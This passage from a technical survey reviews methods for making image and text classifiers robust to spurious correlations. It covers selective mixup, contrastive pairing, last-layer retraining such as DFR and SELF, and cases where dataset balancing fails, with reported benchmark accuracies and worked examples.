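2. With probability p, pair each image with one that has the same label but a different attribute. Otherwise, pair each with one that has the same attribute but a different label.
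3. Train on λ times the first image plus 1 − λ times the second, and blend the labels the same way.

Blending a waterbird on a lake with a waterbird in a forest gives an image still labelled "waterbird" whose background is part lake and part forest. Blending a waterbird and a landbird that are both in a forest gives a mixed label that a model can't predict from the background. Choosing these pairs requires attribute labels. Yao and colleagues used both kinds of pair equally often on Waterbirds and CelebA, and only same-label pairs on CivilComments.

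Worst-group accuracy was 89.2% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. Giving small groups more weight reached 88.0% and 83.3%, and Group DRO reached 90.6% and 87.2%. Yao and colleagues attribute the gains to cancelling spurious correlations, not just to more varied data. As evidence, they report that ordinary mixup combined with extra weight for small groups reached only 85.6% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA.

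They didn't test the same pairs without blending them, but Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) did in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*. They put both images of each pair into the batch unmixed, then dropped half the images at random to keep the batch size the same. On Waterbirds, pairs with the same background and different labels worked best. These pairs did about as well unmixed as mixed, and no better than group balancing. Teney and colleagues conclude that resampling explains the whole gain on that dataset.

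Blending can still help in some cases. On a dataset of school yearbook portraits, mixing pairs from the same class improved results even though such pairs don't change the class proportions, and adding class balancing gave the best result. On all five datasets that Teney and colleagues studied, resampling explained some or all of the improvement.

They also warn that the implicit resampling will hurt performance if an imbalance in the training data is still present when the model is used. On a dataset of paper titles with 172 subject categories, making the categories equally common hurt performance badly because the test set was closer to the original proportions.

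### Contrasting the pairs

Correct-n-Contrast, from Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, uses pairs to shape the network's internal features. It needs no attribute labels for training, because like Just Train Twice (JTT) it starts with a network that probably relies on the spurious attribute:

1. Train a strongly regularised network in the ordinary way, and record its prediction for every training image.
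2. Pick an image as the anchor. Draw several "positives" with the same label but a different prediction, and several "negatives" with a different label but the same prediction.
3. Train a second network to classify all these images and to give the anchor features similar to those of the positives and unlike those of the negatives.

Suppose the anchor is a waterbird on water and the first network classifies images by their background. The positives are waterbirds on land, and the negatives are landbirds on water. These negatives are the same examples that matching would choose as the anchor's partners.

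The loss for the features is

−log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (Σ exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ)) ]

where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the feature vectors of the anchor, a positive and a negative, all scaled to length 1, and τ is a constant. It is low when the anchor is much closer to the positives than to the negatives.

Correct-n-Contrast reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, compared with 83.8% and 81.5% for JTT. Group DRO, which used attribute labels, reached 89.9% and 88.9%. On CivilComments, Correct-n-Contrast's worst-group accuracy was close to JTT's (68.9% against 69.3%), but its average accuracy was about nine points lower.

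As with LISA, most of the benefit seems to come from the choice of pairs. When Zhang and colleagues chose positives and negatives by label alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, about the same as the 62.6% from ordinary training. It rose to 82.2% when they chose positives by both label and prediction but still chose negatives by label alone.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, within each class, the gap between worst-group loss and average loss is at most a constant times the average distance between the features of its groups, plus an error term that is large for small groups. For the 56 waterbirds on land, the error term at 95% confidence is 0.73 times the highest possible loss, so the theorem guarantees little for the group that matters most. The experiments are better evidence that bringing the groups' features closer together helps.

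### Sampling diverse batches

Some datasets have hundreds of environments, and comparing every pair takes a lot of computation. *Diversity Boosted Learning for Domain Generalization with Large Number of Domains* (Leng, Tang and Bian, 2022) introduces DOMI, which trains on a varied selection of them. DOMI uses a determinantal point process, a method of random selection that makes similar items unlikely to be chosen together. For two items with similarity s, the probability of choosing both is proportional to 1 − s², so a pair with similarity 0.1 is about five times as likely to be chosen as a pair with similarity 0.9.

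1. Train a network to recognise the environment but not the label, and average its features over each environment.
2. Use these averages to select a diverse set of environments.
3. Train an ordinary network on the selected environments, and average its features over each batch.
4. Use these averages to select a diverse set of batches.

The last two steps target misleading features of the object itself, such as the colour of an animal's fur.

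In a small example, Leng and colleagues chose three cats and three lions from a set of twelve cats and lions. Classifying the chosen animals by background was right 68% of the time when the choice was random and 50% when it favoured diverse backgrounds. Classifying them by fur colour was right 86% of the time when the choice was random and 77% when it favoured diverse animals. Diversity weakens correlations but isn't guaranteed to remove them, because the method doesn't look for examples that share an attribute and have different labels.

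The gains on real tasks were modest. On rotated pictures of clothing, with training at 61 angles and testing at angles outside that range, accuracy was 40.9% with random environments, 41.7% with diverse environments, and 43.4% with both diverse environments and diverse batches. On rotated digits, selecting batches lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 76.9%, perhaps because it discarded useful data. Leng and colleagues also warn that diverse environments can be small, so a diverse selection may contain much less data than a random one. In a wildlife dataset, some cameras took fewer than 20 photographs and others more than 2,000.

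### Wrong partners and missing ones

Incorrect matches bring back some of the spurious correlation. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% of a two-class dataset, and a share r of the partners have the wrong colour. A wrong partner differs from the original in both label and colour, so it repeats the correlation instead of countering it. Colour then agrees with the label in 50% + 40% × r of the batch, or 60% if a quarter of the partners are wrong.

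This may help explain the poor two-class result on ColoredMNIST, but probably not all of it. The digit itself agrees with the label 75% of the time, so in the 90% environment more than 60% of the partners would have to be wrong before colour predicted the label less well than the digit. The network may have kept using colour because it is easier to learn. The inferred Z could also be at fault because it has to encode some of the digit's shape. Each label covers five digits, so the label alone doesn't determine which one the decoder should draw. Matching on shape would remove part of the real signal. Wang and colleagues also reused settings tuned for random batches, which may have hurt performance.

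Correct-n-Contrast is also sensitive to wrong partners. Zhang and colleagues tested it on coloured digits where only 0.5% of the images went against the correlation. They first used the true colours instead of the first network's predictions, and worst-group accuracy was 80.6%. It fell to 76.5% when they replaced 1% of the colour labels at random, to 61.3% at 10% and to 53.2% at 25%. Even at 1%, the images wrongly marked as exceptions outnumber the real exceptions. JTT's accuracy fell further over the same range, from 78.4% to 43.6%.

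If a group is empty, examples that need a match from it have no suitable partner. Wang and colleagues' theory rules this out by assuming that every value of Z can occur with every label, and Zhang and colleagues assume at least one training example per group. But the sampling algorithm doesn't check for empty groups. In a version of Waterbirds without the two minority groups, every waterbird is on water, including the closest match for a landbird in a forest. The sampler would add that match anyway, and the background would still predict every label in the batch. Setting a maximum distance for matches would at least reveal the problem, since a suitable limit would reject every pair in this dataset.

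## Retraining only the last layer on balanced data

The methods so far change the data that train the whole network. It may be enough to balance the data for its last layer.

### Features and their weights

Most image classifiers have two parts. In a ResNet-50, the first part turns an image into 2,048 numbers, called features. The second part, the last layer, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class.

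A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may never have learned to recognise the birds, or it may recognise them but give the background more weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that the second is often true. They found that a Waterbirds image's score is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the image as a landbird. Halving the weight on the background raises the total to 0.5, which corrects the classification without changing the features.

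### Deep feature reweighting

Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), finds new weights as follows:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the whole training set.
2. Take a held-out set with group labels, compute its features, and rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
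4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to this subset by logistic regression, with an L1 penalty (a constant times the sum of the absolute weights).
5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random subsets, and average the weights.

The penalty strength is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues choose it by fitting on half the validation set and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit on the full validation set.

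DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, close to Group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. It reached 74.7% on MultiNLI, three points below Group DRO, and 70.1% on CivilComments, about the same as Group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about four points on the two image datasets, five on CivilComments and less than one on MultiNLI. The first network doesn't have to be good. Retraining raised one Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%.

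### Had the network learned the relevant feature?

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing Waterbirds networks the same birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on the standard data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on full images and 93.7% on the birds alone. A network trained without any minority examples scored 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained only on birds without backgrounds reached 95.5%.

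These networks could clearly recognise the birds, but they may not have learned this from Waterbirds, because they all started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, fitted a last layer to a pretrained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.2%. Training the features on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. With a larger network, pretrained on a dataset that includes many of the same bird types, the figures were 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

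Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments on CelebA provide better evidence. A network trained on CelebA without pretraining had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8%, and retraining its last layer raised this to 85.0%. Pretrained features with no training on CelebA gave only 73.1%, so the first network must have learned most of its hair-colour features from the biased data.

Another test used images whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half showed something harder to classify: a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The bottom half determined the label, but the top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 100%, the networks relied entirely on the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. A new last layer could still classify the digits and clothes in the bottom half well.

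But the result for clothes doesn't show that the network had learned about clothes. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top halves alone and then fitted a last layer to classify the bottom halves. Accuracy was 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. When the correlation in the training data was 100%, only the accuracy for digits, 99%, was clearly better than the control. When the correlation was 95% or 99%, accuracy on all three tasks was higher than in the control and nearly as high as for networks trained without the misleading half. A few exceptions in the training data therefore seem to be enough for a network to learn the harder feature.

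Theory is less encouraging, because in the simplified two-layer network that Deng and colleagues analyse, the spurious feature grows quickly while the relevant one barely changes from its starting value. A new last layer would therefore have little of the relevant feature to use. This prediction fits the result for vehicles at 100%, but not the one for CelebA.

If ordinary training already learns good features, methods that train the whole network for robustness may mostly be improving the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with Group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of each model, the accuracies were 91.1% and 90.0%. On all six datasets, the robust training methods were at most one or two points better than ordinary training once the last layers had been retrained.

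### Fewer parameters, less memorisation

A full network can fit each exception separately, so weighting the examples can end up having no effect. Retraining only the last layer makes exceptions harder to fit this way because the features are fixed, and the classifier can't learn a new one for a single odd image. For two classes, the last layer has only 2,049 parameters, compared with more than 20 million in the whole network.

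A small dataset can still have fewer images than the last layer has features. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so each fit uses 532. With more features than images, a linear classifier can usually fit every image exactly, whatever the labels. The L1 penalty counters this by setting many weights to zero. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging several fits also helps. On CelebA, a single fit reached about 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%.

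*SAGE* reran DFR without either step, and the rerun fell 25 points short on CelebA. Leaving out each step accounts for a loss of less than four points, so the omissions explain little of the shortfall.

Retraining more of the network didn't help. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained different numbers of layers from scratch on balanced validation data.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
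|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| Last two layers | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Last block of layers | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| Whole network | 35.6 | 77.8 |

The last row overstates the harm from training extra parameters, because starting from scratch also discards the pretraining. Fine-tuning a whole pretrained network on the balanced validation data gave 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about four points below DFR on each.

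### How much held-out data is enough?

DFR used 532 images on Waterbirds and 728 on CelebA, where the validation set has 182 blond men. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* tests whether fewer minority examples are enough. On CelebA, the full retraining set had 92 portraits from each group. Cutting the blond men to a quarter left 23, and extra blond women replaced those removed, so the total and the class balance stayed the same.

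On average across the four standard benchmarks, retraining with a quarter of the worst-group examples gave 67% of the full improvement over ordinary training. Some of that improvement came from balancing the classes, and the reduced sets were still class-balanced. On Waterbirds, results became erratic when fewer than ten worst-group images remained.

### Choosing examples by disagreement

Someone still has to label the groups in the held-out set. The same paper introduces selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which doesn't need group labels for retraining and needs class labels for only a few examples. EVaLS chooses its retraining examples by their loss, which requires a class label for every candidate. The main version of SELF instead uses disagreements between an early and a final model, as mentioned earlier:

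1. Train a network in the ordinary way, and keep a copy from early in training.
2. Run both versions on unlabelled held-out examples, and measure how much their predicted probabilities differ.
3. Ask for the class labels of the *n* examples with the largest differences.
4. Fine-tune the existing last layer on these examples, with the classes balanced.

The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p and q are the final and early models' probabilities for each class. If the final model is 90% sure that an image shows a waterbird and the early one only 20%, the divergence is 1.15. If they are 95% and 90% sure, it is 0.02.

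SELF needed as few as 20 class labels, and always less than 3% of the labels in the held-out set. The table compares it with other ways of choosing the retraining data, including a version of SELF that picks examples at random.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out data, unbalanced | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| All held-out data, class-balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
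| SELF, random examples | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| SELF, largest disagreements | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| Group-balanced (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Disagreement comes close to DFR on all four datasets, but selecting examples by disagreement clearly helps only on MultiNLI. On CelebA, random examples provide more than half of SELF's gain over class-balanced retraining, although their results varied widely between runs. Fine-tuning the old weights on a small set may therefore matter as much as finding minority examples.

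Choosing the examples that the final model misclassifies worked worse on CivilComments, at 62.7%. One suggested reason, that such examples are too difficult for a last layer to learn with fixed features, can't fully explain this. On MultiNLI, the retrained layer got none of its selected examples right but still reached 72.2% on the test set.

SELF still uses a small group-labelled validation set to choose its settings, including *n*. *SAGE* avoids this by generating the retraining data. It clusters the training images, fine-tunes an image generator to draw each cluster, and retrains the last layer on equal numbers of generated images. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, about three points below DFR's published scores. *SAGE* also adds generated images to the main training set, so these scores don't measure the effect of retraining alone.

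### Balance or new data?

Retraining the last layer on group-balanced held-out data both balances the groups and uses examples that the features were never fitted to. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* suggested that using held-out examples might help even without balancing the groups. Training on 95% of the data and retraining the last layer on the other 5%, with class balancing in both steps, raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced training on all the data. The paper calls this a "free lunch" because both parts had the same group imbalance and the procedure needed no extra data.

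Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that last-layer retraining works by countering neural collapse, in which long training pulls the features of all examples in a class towards a single point. Held-out examples would not collapse in this way, so retraining on them might produce a better classifier. But the features didn't collapse even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

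They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, both in the training set used to learn the features and in the held-out set used to retrain the last layer, while keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they included the held-out examples in ordinary training too. Retraining significantly improved accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it lowered accuracy when the held-out set was less balanced. A retrained model was about as accurate as a model trained the ordinary way on data with the same ratio as the held-out set.

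Hill and colleagues conclude that the free lunch came mostly from a weak baseline. On CelebA and CivilComments, last-layer retraining was compared with class oversampling, which collapses during long training. Retraining only a linear layer avoids the collapse. On Waterbirds, they point out that the earlier paper's main results came from retraining on half the validation set, which has balanced backgrounds. This doesn't explain the gain from splitting the training set alone, but 5% of that set contains only about three waterbirds on land, so chance may have contributed.

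They always retrained the last layer on held-out examples, so their experiment doesn't show that new data are unnecessary. Kirichenko and colleagues had compared retraining on balanced data used to train the features with retraining on balanced data held out from that training.

| Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
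| Balanced training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Balanced training data, with minority groups kept out of feature training | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
| Balanced validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

On CelebA, retraining the last layer on 728 new portraits worked better than retraining it on 5,548 that the network had already trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that minority examples have different features in the training set than in the test set. If the network has memorised a blond man, his features already indicate the right answer, and the last layer learns little from him about other blond men. Keeping the blond men out of feature training removed the problem. The network could still learn about hair colour because it had to tell blond women from other women.

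Together, the two studies suggest that new data help only if they are better balanced, and that balancing works better with new data than with old. Equal groups aren't always best, though. Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

### When the features are missing

Retraining the last layer can only use features the network has already learned. Without pretraining, the 4,795 Waterbirds training images were too few to teach a network much about birds, and DFR raised the network's worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%.

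A feature can also be present but too weak. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

Retraining the last layer doesn't always help. Izmailov and colleagues tried it on networks that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, where most of the positive images show a chest drain, a sign of treatment. It often made little difference, which suggested to them that the last layer was already weighting the networks' features well.

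## Correlations that balancing leaves in place or creates

Balancing guarantees only that the label Y and the spurious attribute Z are independent in the training data. Images contain other features, and some of these may also predict the label. Training on balanced data, whether for one layer or a whole network, therefore relies on there being no other misleading correlations.

### When balanced training gives the right model

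Schrouff and colleagues work out when the assumption holds. They want a model whose average loss, or risk, stays the same when the link between label and attribute changes. A model f is risk-invariant if

R_P(f) = R_P′(f) for all distributions P and P′ in a chosen family

The family here contains every distribution that a correlation shift can produce, so only P(Z|Y) varies. A Waterbirds classifier is risk-invariant if its loss is the same whether 95% or 5% of waterbirds appear on water. The classifier should also be optimal, meaning its risk is as low as possible, because a classifier that always answers "landbird" is risk-invariant too.

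Let C be the part of the input that is linked to the label but not directly to the attribute, such as the bird. Let R be the rest, which includes the background and any feature that depends on both, such as fur colour that varies with an animal's habitat. The best model for jointly balanced data is risk-invariant and optimal if two conditions hold in the training data (⊥ means "is independent of"):

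- C ⊥ Z | Y: among birds of one type, the bird's appearance is unrelated to the background.
- R ⊥ (Y, C) | Z: among images with one type of background, the rest of the image is unrelated to the bird.

Joint balancing gives each combination of Y and Z the frequency P(Y)P(Z). Under these conditions, the balanced distribution is therefore

Q(C, R, Y, Z) = P(C|Y) · P(R|Z) · P(Y) · P(Z)

Summing over Z leaves P(C|Y) · P(Y) · P(R). The factor P(R) is the same for every label, so it cancels out of the label probabilities, and the prediction depends on C alone. Waterbirds should roughly meet both conditions, because its designers pasted the birds onto separate photographs. The conditions are sufficient for balancing to work, but not necessary.

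### Four causal graphs and their tests

Schrouff and colleagues apply the conditions to four causal graphs. In each one, hidden causes create a correlation between Y and Z.

| Case | Causal links | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Purely spurious | The label causes C, and the attribute causes R | None |
| Second attribute | As above, but another attribute V, correlated with Y and Z, also leaves a mark on the input | R is related to Y even when Z is known |
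| Entangled feature | As in the purely spurious case, but the label and the attribute jointly cause one feature | R is related to Y even when Z is known |
| Text causes the label | C causes the label, and the attribute causes R | C is related to Z once Y is known |

They tested the first three cases on handwritten digits. The task was to tell small digits from large ones, and the spurious attribute was a patch of red or blue noise at the top of the image. In the unbalanced data, one label made up 95% of the images with one colour and apparently 10% of those with the other. (The paper's formula for the second figure must contain a misprint, since its two probabilities add up to 1.05 instead of 1.) For the last case, they fine-tuned BERT to predict whether readers would find an Amazon review helpful. The spurious attribute was an ending, either "xxxx" or "yyyy", added to words such as "the"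 and "my".

| Accuracy | On data like the training data | On data without the correlation | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, purely spurious, unbalanced | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 |
| Digits, purely spurious, balanced | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Digits, second attribute, balanced | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Digits, entangled feature, balanced | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 |
| Reviews, class-balanced | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 |
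| Reviews, jointly balanced | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 |

In the purely spurious case, balancing worked as the theory predicts. Schrouff and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recover the colour from the network's internal features. Its accuracy was 99.6% before balancing and 48.6% afterwards, which is no better than chance.

The second attribute was a green cross in the top left or top right corner. Balancing by colour left the position of the cross correlated with the label, and the network apparently used the position. The table has no result without balancing for this case or the entangled one, so it shows that balanced models can still fail but not how much balancing helped.

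### Why the entangled model scored zero

In the entangled case, the colour depended on both the label Y and the attribute Z. The colour, coded as 0 or 1, was 1 if Y, Z or both were 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose all four combinations of Y and Z are equally common, as after group balancing. An image with colour 0 always has label 0. An image with colour 1 is equally likely to come from any of the other three groups, so its label is 1 two thirds of the time. The colour therefore predicts Y even though Z carries no information about Y. A model that uses only the colour gives label 1 an average probability of 2/3 when Z = 1 and 1/3 when Z = 0, so its predictions still depend on the attribute.

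The worst-group accuracy was probably zero because the colour no longer depended on the label in the test set. Some test images with label 1 would then have colour 0, a combination that never occurred in training. A network that always answered "0" for that colour would get this whole group wrong. The overall accuracy of 67.2% fits this explanation, because a model that got one of four equal groups entirely wrong and averaged about 90% on the others would score close to that.

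The minimax theorem for balanced data avoids this problem by assuming that Y and Z are independent once the image is known. That assumption fails here, because any image with colour 1 and Z = 0 must have Y = 1.

### When the text causes the label

For the reviews, joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9% and made the model less dependent on the word endings. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that the model is still not the best possible, because its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 65.8% for the class-balanced model. That comparison is not quite fair, because the class-balanced model was tested on data where the endings helped it. Without that help, it scored 55.8%. The theory supports their conclusion better than this comparison does.

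Suppose there are 200 reviews, 100 with ending A and 100 with ending B, and half of each set are well written. Readers find the following shares helpful. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|
| Well written | 90% | 50% |
| Badly written | 50% | 10% |

This makes 70 of the A reviews and 30 of the B reviews helpful. Joint balancing reweights the reviews so that each ending has the equivalent of 50 helpful and 50 unhelpful ones. Of the 30 unhelpful A reviews, 25 are badly written, so weighting them more heavily increases the share of bad writing in A. Of the 30 helpful B reviews, 25 are well written, so weighting them more heavily increases the share of good writing in B. After balancing, about 40% of the A reviews and 60% of the B reviews are well written, compared with 50% of each before. Balancing has removed the correlation between ending and helpfulness but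 created one between ending and writing quality.

A model trained on these balanced data would still predict slightly better by using the endings. In the balanced data, well-written reviews are helpful 79% of the time with ending A and 70% with ending B. A model that used only writing quality would estimate 74% for a well-written review, although the true figure is 70%.

### How balancing can spoil a regulariser

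Some regularisers penalise a model when its outputs differ between values of Z. Schrouff and colleagues use a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two sets of outputs are. For the reviews, the penalty pushes the model's outputs towards the same distribution for both endings.

This aim is sensible in the original data, where writing quality is unrelated to the ending. A model can satisfy the penalty by ignoring the endings and still use everything it has learned about quality. But in the example's balanced data, B reviews are better written on average, so the penalty discourages a model from correctly giving them higher scores on average.

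The experiments support this. On the original reviews, a medium or strong penalty kept accuracy almost constant as the correlation's strength varied in the test data. On jointly balanced reviews, a medium penalty made accuracy vary more, and models with similar penalties were less accurate overall. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty without balancing when the text causes the label.

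When the label causes the image, Schrouff and colleagues compare outputs separately for each label. Adding this penalty to balanced training made little difference in the purely spurious case and greatly improved worst-group accuracy in the entangled one. With a second attribute, the penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance level. They think it removed whatever was related to Z, including useful information about the digit, and left the network relying on the green cross.

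### The CelebA case study

The causal graph is usually unknown for real photographs. Schrouff and colleagues tried to infer it for CelebA from how different remedies fail. They trained a VGG, an older type of image network, and tested every version on balanced data.

| | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 79.1 | 31.4 | 0.243 |
| Balanced training data | 83.9 | 67.4 | 0.125 |
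| Balanced, with pretraining | 87.4 | 72.6 | 0.111 |
| Original, with MMD penalty | 81.3 | 14.6 | 0.001 |

Balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy but left it well below the average accuracy. Pretraining hardly changed the gap in error rates between men and women, so Schrouff and colleagues doubt that poor features are the main problem. The penalty removed that gap but lowered worst-group accuracy to 14.6%, which they take as a sign of another confounder.

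This diagnosis is tentative. The penalised model had almost the same error rate for men and women with the same hair colour, so if the worst group is blond, the model must have misclassified most blond people of either gender. An overly strong penalty could cause this even without a second attribute. Worst-group accuracy also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

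In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars, an image dataset with two known spurious attributes. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background agrees with the label in 95% of training images, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both disagree with the label in only 0.25% of training images.

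The training set has 4,000 images of each type of car. Of these, 3,610 have the usual background and object, 190 have an unusual background and the usual object, 190 have the usual background and an unusual object, and 10 have an unusual background and an unusual object. The accuracies below follow from the paper's figures.

| Training method | Unusual background only | Unusual object only | Both unusual | Average, weighted as in training |
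|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 | 97.6 |
| Subsampling by background | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 | 92.6 |
| Subsampling by object | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 | 93.1 |
| Subsampling by both | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| Group DRO with both labels | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 | 91.6 |
| Deep feature reweighting with both labels | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 | 89.7 |

Subsampling by background solved the background problem, but accuracy on cars with an unusual object fell by 30 points. Subsampling by object had the reverse effect, and accuracy on unusual backgrounds fell by almost 50 points.

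This may be because balancing the background keeps about 800 of the 8,000 images. The object still agrees with the label in 95% of them, so the correlation is as strong as before, but the number of images that contradict it falls from 400 to about 40. The network can also no longer use the background, so the object becomes the easiest remaining clue.

Subsampling by background did raise accuracy on cars where both clues were misleading, from 28% to 57%. A practitioner who cares only about the worst group would still prefer it to ordinary training. Subsampling by object barely improved accuracy on these cars.

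Balancing both attributes avoids the trade-off but discards most of the data. The rarest groups have 10 images each, so subsampling every group to that size leaves 80 images in total, and average accuracy falls to 71.1%. A third independent attribute with an equally strong correlation would reduce the expected size of the rarest groups to half an image. Group DRO, which keeps all the data, did much better when given labels for both attributes.

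Methods that infer the attribute have trouble because a network learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one epoch, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice with a one-epoch first model therefore reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object. A two-epoch first model had the opposite effects.

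Li, Evtimov and colleagues also found an unplanned shortcut. Many ImageNet training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, an attribute nobody could have balanced before discovering it. Adding a similar watermark to the test images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy over all 1,000 classes from 76.1% to 49.4%.

Their remedy, called Last Layer Ensemble, alters the images instead of resampling them. It trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, such as a swapped background, and another classifier that sets how much each layer counts toward the prediction. On UrbanCars, accuracy was 90.8% when both clues were misleading. The method doesn't need attribute labels for the images, but someone has to know which attributes to alter. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, lists how shortcuts influence one another as a topic for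 future research.

Class balancing can even skew the frequency of an attribute. In an example from Schrouff and colleagues, a quarter of the data have label 1. All of these and a third of the rest have a certain attribute, so it is present in half the data. After class balancing, it is present in two thirds.

### Balanced labels and gendered predictions

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) looked for a similar problem in ordinary photographs. It used COCO, where the task is to name the objects in a picture, and imSitu, where the task is to name the activity. In both datasets, some labels are associated with men and others with women.

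They measured leakage, which is how often a second classifier correctly guesses a person's gender, from both the correct labels and the trained model's outputs. Because the model makes mistakes, they added random errors to the correct labels until these were only as accurate as the model, and then compared the two. The remaining difference in leakage is bias amplification. They then discarded images until each label occurred about equally often with men and women.

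| Gender guessed correctly | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From correct labels | 67.7 | 53.2 | 68.3 | 54.0 |
| From labels with random errors | 60.5 | 52.9 | 56.5 | 53.2 |
| From the model's outputs | 70.5 | 63.2 | 76.9 | 74.8 |
| Bias amplification | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

Balancing made the labels nearly uninformative about gender, but bias amplification didn't fall. Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled features. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are cooking, but children often appear in cooking scenes and appear more often with women than with men. A model that associates children with cooking will predict "cooking" too often for women. COCO labels only 80 kinds of object, so many such features could exist. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2023) later found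 that visual cues correlated with gender are ubiquitous in COCO, which supports this explanation.

Leakage from the model's outputs did fall, by 7 points on COCO but only 2 on imSitu. The comparison with the labels may exaggerate amplification, because the second classifier was given the model's numerical scores but only yes-or-no labels. Scores can contain more information about gender even when the model's final answers are unbiased.

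Balancing also reduced COCO from 22,826 images to 6,156 and lowered the model's average precision from 58.2% to 48.2%. Wang, Zhao and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, which penalises a network if another network can recover gender from its features. On the original data, it reduced amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points, and average precision fell by only 1.9 points. Combining it with balancing reduced amplification to 2.5 points, but average precision fell to 43.7%.

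### Balancing words, pairs of words and everything else

If unlabelled features cause the trouble, one response is to balance more of them. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this has no good stopping point. They start from a proposal by Gardner and colleagues to treat any correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. Consider four training examples for judging whether a phrase is positive:

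| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

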